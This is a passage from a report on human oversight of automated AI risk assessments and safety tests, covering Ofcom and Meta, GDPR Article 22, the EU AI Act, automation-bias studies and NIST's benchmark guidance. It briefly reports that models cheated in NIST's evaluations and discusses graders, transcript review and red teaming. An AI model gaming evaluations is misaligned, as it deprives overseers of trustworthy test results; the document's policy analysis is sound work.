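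On 6 June 2025, a week after NPR's report, the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, sent Ofcom a letter titled *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act*. Its 24 signatories included the children's charity NSPCC, the Internet Watch Foundation and Arturo Bejar, who had led work on integrity and care at Meta. They asked Ofcom to say publicly that risk assessments would not normally be suitable and sufficient if they were "wholly or predominantly produced through automation".

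The signatories complained separately about the transfer of reviews to product teams. They also suggested that Meta might have to assess the risks of changing its review process, because the Act requires risk assessments to take governance into account. This argument doesn't depend on how automation is defined, since it would apply equally if Meta had kept human reviewers but moved them under the managers whose products they reviewed.

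The letter went slightly beyond NPR's evidence. The signatories wrote that Meta intended to automate 90% of its assessments, including those in sensitive areas, whereas NPR had reported "up to" 90% and said Meta was considering automating the sensitive areas. More importantly, NPR's documents concerned Meta's internal reviews of individual products, while the Act requires an assessment of each service as a whole. The two overlap, because a company must carry out a further assessment before significantly changing a service. But NPR's report did not establish that Meta was automating the assessments it prepares under UK law.

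Andy Burrows, chief executive of the Molly Rose Foundation, called for "expert human oversight" in *Charities speak out against Meta’s plans to automate risk assessments*, a statement the charity published with the letter. This is a looser demand than the letter's, since a company could automate most of an assessment and still have an expert oversee it.

### What Ofcom requires

The standard mainly concerns what an assessment contains. Under Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026), an assessment of illegal content must be specific to the service and reflect its risks accurately. It must cover 18 kinds of priority illegal content, such as terrorism and fraud, and any other illegal content that may appear. For each priority kind, the company judges how likely and how serious the harm would be, then rates the risk as negligible, low, medium or high.

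The company must consider its users, features, algorithms and business model, as well as unintended ways people might use the service. It should at least consult user complaints and other relevant data it already holds. If that is not enough for an accurate assessment, Ofcom suggests further evidence, such as product tests, expert advice or the output of content moderation systems. A company that fails to carry out a suitable and sufficient assessment risks a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

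The rules on records address people's role in risk assessments. Ofcom's *Record-Keeping and Review Guidance* (2026) calls for the record to include who completed the assessment, who is responsible for it and who approved it. The record should also explain how the company carried out the assessment and what evidence it used.

Ofcom relied on this requirement when it first responded to the campaigners. Figueiredo (2025) reports in *Meta denies using AI in risk decisions after UK groups raise concern with regulator* that Meta denied on 9 June 2025 that it used AI to make decisions about risk. Ofcom said that it was reviewing the letter and that the staff who completed, reviewed and approved an assessment must sign it.

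Ten days later, Ofcom officials gave a fuller answer, which Figueiredo reported in *Platforms can use AI in risk assessments if humans are in charge, UK regulator says* (2025). They said companies could use AI to help with their assessments as long as people were involved and remained accountable. The campaigners were unhappy. Molly Rose Foundation's December briefing, *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025), described Ofcom as "relaxed" about Meta's use of generative AI, provided the assessments met the legal standard.

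Ofcom's answer guarantees that a person signs off, but not necessarily that they review the AI's draft properly. An employee who approves the draft after a quick look counts as involved and accountable, just like one who checks the evidence and changes the ratings.

Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) covers 104 assessment records from the first year of the rules and reports "notable issues" with how companies carried out assessments and kept records. According to the foundation's briefing, two-thirds of companies failed to meet the requirement to name a person responsible for making sure the assessment was robust. No social media platform rated itself high-risk for content about suicide, self-harm or depression, and one major platform rated itself low-risk for every harm it assessed.

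These problems may have had nothing to do with AI, since companies could have chosen implausibly low ratings by hand. Ofcom explains in *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026) that it told 11 platforms it had serious concerns, and that all of them sent revised assessments or more information. Snapchat revised its assessment so much that it will have to add a broad range of safety measures. The foundation had wanted Ofcom to take enforcement action sooner rather than rely mainly on private discussions.

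### How to measure "predominantly"

The rule in the campaigners' letter would require Ofcom to decide when an assessment was mostly automated. For example, Ofcom would have to decide whether the rule covered a 100-page assessment with 19 risk ratings if software drafted it and two specialists then spent a week checking the evidence, rewrote ten pages and changed three ratings.

| What Ofcom counts | Share automated |
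|---|---|
| Pages left as the software wrote them | 90% |
| Ratings left as the software proposed them | 84% |
| Working time | Close to zero |
| Ratings that no person examined | Zero |

An employee at another company might spend an afternoon rewording an AI draft without checking any of the evidence. Judged by its text, this assessment would be entirely human. A rule based on text would reject the careful assessment and accept the careless one. It would also give companies a reason to pay people to rephrase drafts. A rule against "wholly" automated assessments would be clearer but even easier to avoid, because one human edit could be enough.

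Meta's 90% figure also does not establish how many assessments the proposed rule would catch, because it describes a share of many reviews, while the rule applies to each assessment. A company could automate nine of ten assessments completely and write the tenth by hand, or it could automate 90% of the work in all ten. The overall share of automation is the same, but the rule might catch nine assessments in the first case and ten in the second.

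Ofcom would also have to decide what counts as automation. Its guidance accepts results from content moderation systems as evidence, and software produces much of it. A company that used more data about its own service might look more automated than one that relied on its managers' impressions.

Still, one advantage of the proposal is that a company that automated most of the work on a risk assessment would normally have to show why the assessment was good enough. To reject an assessment on its content, Ofcom now has to find what is wrong or missing in a document about a service that the company knows far better. Ofcom's first-year review covered more than 100 assessments and over 10,000 pages, and AI makes the task harder because a company can produce a long, polished assessment with little thought. The word "predominantly" is vague, but Ofcom has written guidance on "suitable and sufficient",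 which is also vague.

Ofcom could get much of the same benefit by asking for better records. For each risk rating, a company could record who or what proposed it, who examined the evidence, whether that person worked for the product team, and whether they changed the rating. This would cover both of Meta's changes. The guidance already calls for details of how a company carried out its assessment, so Ofcom may not need a new law to ask for these records. The records would not prove that the reviewer had looked carefully.

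Ofcom can also judge an assessment by what it missed. The foundation took this approach in a September 2025 letter about Meta's chatbots, *Meta's AI products and compliance with the Online Safety Act*. After a Reuters investigation, Meta had changed how the chatbots dealt with teenagers and called its earlier guidelines a mistake. Its assessment of risks to children was due by 24 July, but the guidelines stayed in force for several weeks afterwards. The foundation argued that a sufficient assessment would have identified the risks Meta was now rushing to fix, and asked Ofcom to investigate. The foundation did not blame automation. The drawback of this test is that the evidence often arrives only after people have been exposed to the harm.

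For now, outsiders have to rely on Ofcom for any of these checks. In *Meta's children risk assessments*, a response to a freedom of information request, Ofcom explained that the law barred it from disclosing information about a business without that business's consent, and that none of the exceptions applied. The largest services will have to publish summaries of their assessments, but these need to include only the findings, not how much of the work was automated.

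### The Instagram Instants investigation

On 6 October 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into Instants, an Instagram feature that Meta launched in May for sharing content that disappears after someone views it. Ofcom is examining whether Meta failed to carry out suitable and sufficient assessments of illegal content and risks to children before the launch. This is Ofcom's first formal investigation of Meta under the Online Safety Act, according to NDTV's *UK Regulator Probes Meta's Instagram Instants, 1st Under Online Safety Act*.

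Neither Ofcom's announcement nor Meta's published reply mentions automated reviews, so the case is not evidence that automation caused a failure. Ofcom has not yet decided whether there was a failure.

Meta replied that it had "conducted a risk analysis" and briefed Ofcom several times before the launch, according to LBC's *Ofcom opens investigation into Meta over potential failure to comply with Online Safety Act*. It also pointed out that Instants blocks screenshots and forwarding and automatically applies Instagram's protections for teenagers. The dispute may therefore depend on whether Meta's analysis met the legal standard, not whether Meta did one. Good protections would not resolve the dispute, because the Act requires a company to assess the risks of a significant change before making it.

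Ofcom had already warned companies in March that it expected them to tell it they had assessed significant updates before releasing them. George Lusty, its director of enforcement, compared launching an unassessed feature to selling a new car without testing it properly.

If Ofcom provisionally finds a breach, Meta can respond before the final decision. Ofcom can then impose a fine or require Meta to take specific steps. In some cases it can also replace a company's risk rating with its own. In *Investigation into the provider of Im.ge*, an image-hosting service, Ofcom provisionally found that the provider had not carried out a proper risk assessment. It proposed to treat the service as if the provider had rated it high-risk for images of child sexual abuse, which would trigger the safety duties that follow from that rating. Ofcom could use this power without establishing whether a person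 or a machine had produced the assessment.

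## Laws that already require a human reviewer

Ofcom wants people to stay involved in risk assessments and accountable for them. European data protection law has had a similar requirement since 2018 for decisions that software makes about individuals, such as whether to give someone a loan. These rules provide the longest record of what happens when a law requires a human reviewer, although they were not written for safety tests of AI models.

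### Article 22 and "meaningful" involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human involvement. An organisation can still automate such a decision if necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene.

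The word "solely" leaves a loophole. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated where it happens "without human intervention". Read literally, this could let a company avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on each decision.

Regulators have therefore read a further condition into Article 22. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes guidance from a group of European data protection authorities that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK regulator similarly warned that a decision does not escape the article just because a person has "rubberstamped" it. According to Green, regulators who issue such guidance usually expect reviewers to be able to overrule the software, understand how it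 works, and weigh all the relevant information. None of the documents defines "meaningful" precisely.

The UK has since put the idea into law by replacing Article 22 with four new articles, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. The first, Article 22A, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Clicking to approve a decision without considering it is therefore not enough, but the article does not define "meaningful" either.

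### The SCHUFA ruling

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) explains. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely consumers are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method. It kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

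In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation, because SCHUFA, the agency that calculated the score, would not have to give one and the bank would not have the information. Article 22 of the GDPR therefore prohibits this kind of scoring unless one of its exceptions applies.

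Under this ruling, a score's influence in practice matters more than whose name is on the final decision. By the same reasoning, an AI grader's score would count as the release decision if executives almost always followed it. Applying this test would not require counting pages or working hours, which was a difficulty with the campaigners' letter to Ofcom. But the court did not say how much reliance is too much. It also accepted the German court's finding about banks, so the ruling does not distinguish an employee who checks each score and usually agrees with it from one who never checks.

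### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is more specific about what a reviewer must be able to do. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission with amendments up to July 2026, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

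Companies must also enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a fairly weak remedy, and Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how often reviewers accept incorrect output.

The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The value of the second check depends on whether the two people make different mistakes. If each would accept half of all false matches, and their errors were independent, both would accept only a quarter of them. The second check adds very little if the same misleading resemblance convinces both people.

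Article 14 does not apply yet. All of the AI Act's rules were due to apply by August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late.

| High-risk systems | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
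| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant design change |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The same amendments weakened a related duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI. Organisations now only have to take measures to support this. Article 14, which covers oversight of high-risk systems in use, has no record of enforcement. The Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models.

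### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argues that requirements like these mostly do not work. Green examined 41 policy documents on government use of algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for meaningful involvement. All three approaches assume that people can correct the software, but Green finds that most of the evidence suggests they cannot reliably do this.

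Giving people the power to overrule a machine doesn't guarantee that they will use it well, because they may accept its mistakes or overrule it wrongly. Police in London who were using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule risk-scoring tools, typically to detain defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

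One reason human reviewers can miss software's mistakes is that organisations tend to adopt software because it outperforms their staff in some way, then ask the same staff to check it. Judging whether a prediction is wrong can be harder than making one. Giving reviewers explanations of the software's recommendations does not reliably help, since some studies found that explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training can reduce automation bias but does not eliminate it.

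Green's second objection is that a human reviewer can make a bad tool seem acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as the judges kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence. If it does, the court's doubts about its accuracy still matter.

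A reviewer may also take the blame for other people's choices. After a false facial recognition match, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, whose work the chief called "sloppy". Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. An AI developer could similarly blame the employee who signed a test report, even if executives had chosen the grader and set the deadline.

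Green would require a government agency to justify in writing any algorithm it wants to use for important decisions, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after public review and approval. A similar rule for AI testing would require a developer to show that its human reviewers catch errors before counting the reviewers as a safeguard.

Some evidence is more favourable to reviewers. Green mentions that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. Algorithmic advice can also make people more accurate overall, even if they are bad at deciding when to ignore it. Weak review may therefore be better than none, provided nobody uses it to excuse a poor tool.

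### Experiments on automation bias

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms and were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
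|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. These figures probably overstate the harm compared with working without AI, because correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column. The suggestions were also simulated, and a product that was wrong 30% of the time might soon lose its users' trust.

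A 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the original recommendations, and half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. Article 14 requires awareness of automation bias, but awareness was evidently not enough to prevent it here. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

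Bias was less common among the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), who judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. They made their own estimates before seeing the AI's. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold, which corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is those 38 cases as a share of all assessments. The rate would be higher as a share of the assessments in which the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong.

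How many errors reviewers catch also depends on the kind of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they had to understand the rules for what counted to find. Judging whether a chatbot's response breaks a safety policy is more like applying those rules than spotting a typing mistake.

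Beck and colleagues also required half the workers to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These workers rejected fewer incorrect figures but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy barely changed. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, though it was only 75 pence. Workers who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it.

Human review made results fairer in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters. On a measure of gender fairness, where higher is fairer, the AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 on their own and 0.791 after recruiters chose among them. Recruiters who skipped the recommendations and ran their own searches scored 0.813, and those who looked at the recommendations first and then ran their own searches scored highest. The study measured fairness, not whether recruiters found the best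 candidates, but it suggests that human review helps more when reviewers can look beyond the AI's recommendations.

Experiments may also exaggerate automation bias in ordinary work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. The mammogram experiment shows that experts can still be badly misled, so a developer should measure its own reviewers' performance.

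### What a reviewer needs

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) lists four requirements from earlier research: knowledge of the system, power to intervene, control over one's own actions, and the right motives. It also says that time pressure and unclear responsibilities can weaken oversight. Together with the experiments, this suggests four practical conditions for anyone who reviews automated safety tests.

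**Competence.** A reviewer needs to know the subject and the policy well enough to recognise a failure without the grader's help. Job titles and rates of disagreement with the grader are poor evidence of this. In the earlier worked example, a perfect reviewer would disagree with the grader about only one unflagged response in 2,000, so their record would look almost the same as that of a reviewer who approved everything. Yet under some of the guidance Green examined, a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often.

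A better check would add known failures to the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer catches. By the rule of three, a reviewer who catches all of 60 such failures probably misses fewer than 5% of failures of that kind. The planted failures would have to resemble real ones, including those that can be caught only by someone who understands the rules. Reviewers should not be able to tell which failures were planted.

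Direct evidence on how time affects reviewers' accuracy is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure made the experts' errors larger but not more frequent. Beck and colleagues found that slower workers were somewhat more accurate after adjusting for other differences, but the unadjusted correlation was close to zero. However, people tend to defer more when an AI's output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Some checks also take a fixed amount of work. In the worked example, reading 4,400 unflagged responses at one a minute would take about 73 hours, so a tester with only a few days could not do it alone.

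**Independent evidence.** Reviewers who see only the grader's summary have little basis for disagreeing with it, like a bank that has SCHUFA's score but not the factors behind it. They need the original responses, a random sample of those the grader passed, and some results from people or tools independent of the grader. Green cites evidence that people use algorithmic advice better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing it. A safety reviewer could judge a sample of responses before seeing the grader's verdicts.

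**Authority to stop a release.** Article 14 would let a reviewer disregard an AI system's output or stop the system. For a safety test, the equivalent is the power to delay a release until someone resolves the reviewer's objection. Reviewers also need to know that they will not lose their jobs for using this power. The judges in Green's examples already had full authority and often used it badly, so authority is useful only when the other conditions are also met.

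Whoever chooses the automated test should also sign for that choice. Otherwise the reviewer could have to answer for a tool that someone else chose, as the Detroit investigators did.

### Why red teaming is different

A reviewer of loan decisions is given a case and a proposed answer, while a red teamer has to find failures that nobody has pointed out. Evidence that people are bad at correcting a machine's answers therefore does not show that they are bad at inventing attacks.

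A red teamer can also fail far more often than a reviewer and still be useful, because one successful attack in 100 can reveal a serious weakness. A reviewer who was wrong 99 times out of 100 would do more harm than good. Green's argument therefore applies most strongly to grading results, interpreting them and deciding on release, and much less to devising attacks.

Most of these experiments also measure only how often people accept wrong advice. They leave out errors of omission, where people overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, and these matter most in safety testing. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared the US Military Academy with the general public, acknowledges this gap in its design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that such errors occur in aviation and other monitoring work. In safety testing, they would include overlooking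 harmful responses that a grader passed and attacks that an automated red team never tried.

Automation can also narrow what red teamers look for, as it did for some students in the shopping chatbot experiment. Planting known failures in a queue would not detect this, because the failures that matter are ones nobody has thought of yet. A developer could instead have some red teamers work without seeing the automated attacks, then compare what each group finds.

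People affected by automated decisions also help enforce the law on them by complaining. The woman in the SCHUFA case knew that a lender had refused her a loan, and her complaint eventually reached the EU's highest court. When a safety test misses a dangerous failure, nobody is told, and the first person able to complain may be someone the released model has already harmed.

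## NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks

Unlike laws that require human review, a standards body's advice is usually not binding. It can still change how much testing developers automate, especially once buyers and regulators ask for tests that follow it. In the United States, the most relevant advice is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks for language models. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST had apparently not published a final version by early December.

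### What the draft covers

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, lists three groups of practices. Testers should first define what they want to find out and choose benchmarks that suit it. They should then design and run the test and track the results. Finally, they should analyse and report the results. CAISI wrote the draft mainly for technical staff at external evaluators and at companies that build or use AI systems.

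CAISI acknowledges that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives", but the draft sets no quota for human testing. CAISI expects to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. It also asked commenters when automated benchmarks are more or less useful than other methods, so it had not settled how far to rely on them.

According to the draft, benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less well when tasks are subjective, change or involve a person (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). A developer who followed this advice could use a benchmark for virology questions with known answers, but would look for another way to test long conversations with grieving users.

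CAISI also suggests that benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. The low cost does suit these organisations, but they are the least able to notice when a benchmark is unsuitable or its AI grader makes mistakes.

A larger limit is the draft's focus on capabilities, meaning what a model can do, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). A capability score can help a developer decide whether a model needs safeguards, as OpenAI's automated tests do under its Preparedness Framework, but it isn't evidence that the safeguards work.

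### Claims, transcripts and human checking

In the draft, NIST asks testers to qualify their claims, avoid generalising beyond what a benchmark covers, and report uncertainty, for example with confidence intervals. NIST covers the statistics in a companion document, AI 800-3, which distinguishes a model's score on a fixed set of questions from its performance on similar questions. ExecutiveGov reported that the two may differ and need different calculations.

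Suppose a model always gives the same answers and gets 160 of 200 questions right. Its score on those questions is 80%, with no uncertainty. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, 80% is also an estimate of the model's accuracy on the whole pool, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. That accuracy could plausibly be from about 74% to 86%. As with automated attacks, neither the score nor the range supports a claim about a different kind of question.

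Much of the human work is checking whether the test measured what it was supposed to. After finding that models had cheated in some of its own evaluations, NIST advised testers to review transcripts, the records of what a model did during a test, and to use AI tools to help people cover more of them. The draft also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, which would let outsiders look for problems.

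CAISI does not expect transcript-review tools to replace human readers soon. It expects evaluators to keep using both, for instance by having software choose which transcripts people read first. It found that its reviewer models did best when people gave them concrete examples of the behaviour to look for and of what to ignore. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* calls for shared practices for this work. One such practice should be to have people also read some transcripts that the software did not flag.

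### Two objections to the draft

Eighteen civil rights and civil society groups welcomed the draft but wanted it to require more than benchmarks for important decisions about people. As evidence, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes the alliance's own test of whether language models steer homebuyers by race when recommending houses. The alliance scored the responses automatically, but people who then audited the raw data by hand found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the scoring had missed.

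The alliance also concluded from the test that the most important decisions come in the draft's first group of practices, where testers decide what to measure. A well-run benchmark would not detect racial steering if nobody had thought to test for it. The alliance therefore wants legal and compliance staff to help set the objectives. It also wants discriminatory output treated as a worst-case behaviour that testers must assess wherever civil rights law applies.

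The coalition asked NIST to recommend human review, red teaming and field testing alongside automated benchmarks in areas such as housing, lending and criminal justice. It also asked for advice on what to do when a test finds harm. The letter does not report how many errors the manual audit found or how many responses people read, so it supports some human checking but does not show how much is enough. Several of the coalition's demands use the word "require", which goes beyond what voluntary guidance can do.

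The political setting made the coalition's civil rights requests less likely to succeed. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing references to diversity from NIST's main AI risk framework. Slides on NIST's AI work (NIST, 2026) also include this recommendation.

The Princeton researchers objected instead that testers measure the wrong thing when they report only how often a model succeeds, because a model that succeeds often may still be unreliable. In an invented example, two AI agents each attempt the same large set of tasks five times. Agent A always fails the same 30% of tasks, while Agent B has a 30% chance of failing any task on any attempt.

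| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Tasks completed on all five attempts | 70% | 17% |
| Tasks completed at least once | 70% | 99.8% |

A single run would not distinguish these agents. A company could keep Agent A away from the tasks it fails, but it could not predict when Agent B would fail. Agent B would rank far ahead if one success in five attempts counted as a pass, but far behind if all five attempts had to succeed. Someone has to choose between those rules by considering how serious a failure would be.

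Princeton University's evidence comes from more than 500 benchmark runs on 14 leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers repeated each task five times, reworded instructions, introduced technical faults and asked the agents how confident they were. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but reliability improved only marginally. Agents often coped with a technical fault, such as a tool that stopped responding, but failed when the researchers reworded the request. The researchers call these results preliminary because they used few benchmarks. The newest models they tested are now about a year old.

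They also found that some answer keys in τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, were wrong. An agent that was right and confident could therefore lose marks for overconfidence. When the researchers kept only tasks without known grading errors, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own success, although the agents had not changed.

The Princeton researchers criticize current benchmarks in their comment but do not ask for more human testers. They think automated benchmarks are well suited to measuring reliability. They used an AI model to audit transcripts for broken rules and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in the customer service tasks. Final scores would not have revealed this. Their comment gives no figures for how often people agreed with the model's audit.

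NIST's draft guidance encourages testers to consider how people will use a system. It suggests that an agent with 90% accuracy might be suitable for helping a person but not for working alone. This assumes that the person would catch many of the agent's mistakes, which the radiologists in the mammogram experiment often failed to do. A developer should therefore test the person and the agent together before accepting a lower score.

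### The international guidance of July 2026

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on NIST's draft with *Best Practice*, a document for external evaluators available on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute. *Best Practice* still links to the January version of AI 800-2. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

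The document refers readers to NIST's draft for more detail on scoring, but its own advice on AI graders is fairly strict. Evaluators should decide explicitly whether to automate grading, because automation can push them towards whatever a machine can score easily. If they automate it, they should compare the grader with human judgments on a representative sample, and do the same for AI tools that search transcripts for cheating. They should also read transcripts themselves, especially those from failed or unusual runs. Automated tests can then serve as a first screen, with people reviewing the results periodically.

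This advice agrees with the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), which draws on a pilot in Singapore. Its lessons include using AI graders "with skill and caution" and keeping human experts closely involved. However, the network does not set a sample size for checking a grader, and detecting rare failures requires a large sample.

The network leaves red teaming out of scope, including automated red teaming. It also excludes assessments that need subject-matter experts, studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It gives evaluators no guidance on interpreting results. An evaluator could follow the whole document and still have no evidence about whether someone could jailbreak the model.

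The network focuses on automated tests because new evaluators will probably start with them. It recommends combining them with other methods, which it may cover later. But the document leaves out much of the work where the case for human judgment is strongest, including expert assessment and interpretation. Until the network or another body covers this work, the most detailed shared advice will be for the tests that require the least human involvement.

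ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, have also been working on a red-teaming standard. It could address when a person must attack a system and when software is enough, which the network leaves open. To be useful to a regulator, it would need to specify what that person must be able to do. Requiring "human involvement" would have the same weakness as it does in data protection law, because a person who watches an automated attacker run would satisfy the requirement.

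### When a benchmark becomes proof of safety

Writing rules for automated tests first risks leading buyers to accept those tests as proof of safety. A purchasing officer who cannot judge a red team's report can still ask whether a supplier followed NIST's practices. Suppliers would then have a reason to pay for benchmarks and skip red teaming.

CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, "select and interpret benchmarks". The two also plan to write "guidelines and checklists" for other agencies, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly inform professional credentials, legal compliance and insurance. None of the frameworks that *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reviews, including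 NIST's earlier risk framework, mandates a specific benchmark. But the paper warns that using scores for compliance or purchasing makes it more important that they measure the right thing.

Developers may also train their models to do well on whatever test becomes standard, as the civil rights coalition warned. NIST has begun to address part of this problem. In July 2026 it started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. This prevents models from memorising the answers.

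One argument for issuing guidance on benchmarks before equally detailed advice on red teaming is that organisations already rely on benchmarks, including bad ones. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, observe that people use benchmarks to decide whether a model is safe for a particular purpose, although many kinds of fault can make the results unreliable. If NIST waited, they would go on using poor tests without guidance.

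This is a good reason to publish the draft but a weaker one for leaving its limits in general terms. Nobody has shown that the draft has displaced human testing. The final version could name claims that a benchmark cannot support alone, such as a claim that a model resists determined attackers. The General Services Administration could add that limit to its checklists. Its agreement with CAISI already includes hands-on testing in real government work, so the agency does not have to rely on benchmark scores.

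NIST's other work gives people a larger role. In a pilot called ARIA, NIST (2025) combined model tests with human red teaming and field tests. Przybocki, a NIST official, said these can reveal effects "that are not known ahead of time", according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. In August 2026, NIST also published a draft called AI 200-2. It helps organisations design their own evaluations instead of relying on one standard test, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains. Corporate Compliance Insights warned compliance staff not to treat the framework as a test that an AI system can pass.

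Human experts can also do their work before an automated test runs. CAISI, which became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026, worked with Scale AI on a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. Experts curated its 600 questions and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The roughly 30 models tested often differed from the experts on how dangerous a question was, so letting a model write or grade such a test without experts would have been risky.

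### Who writes the guidance and who can object

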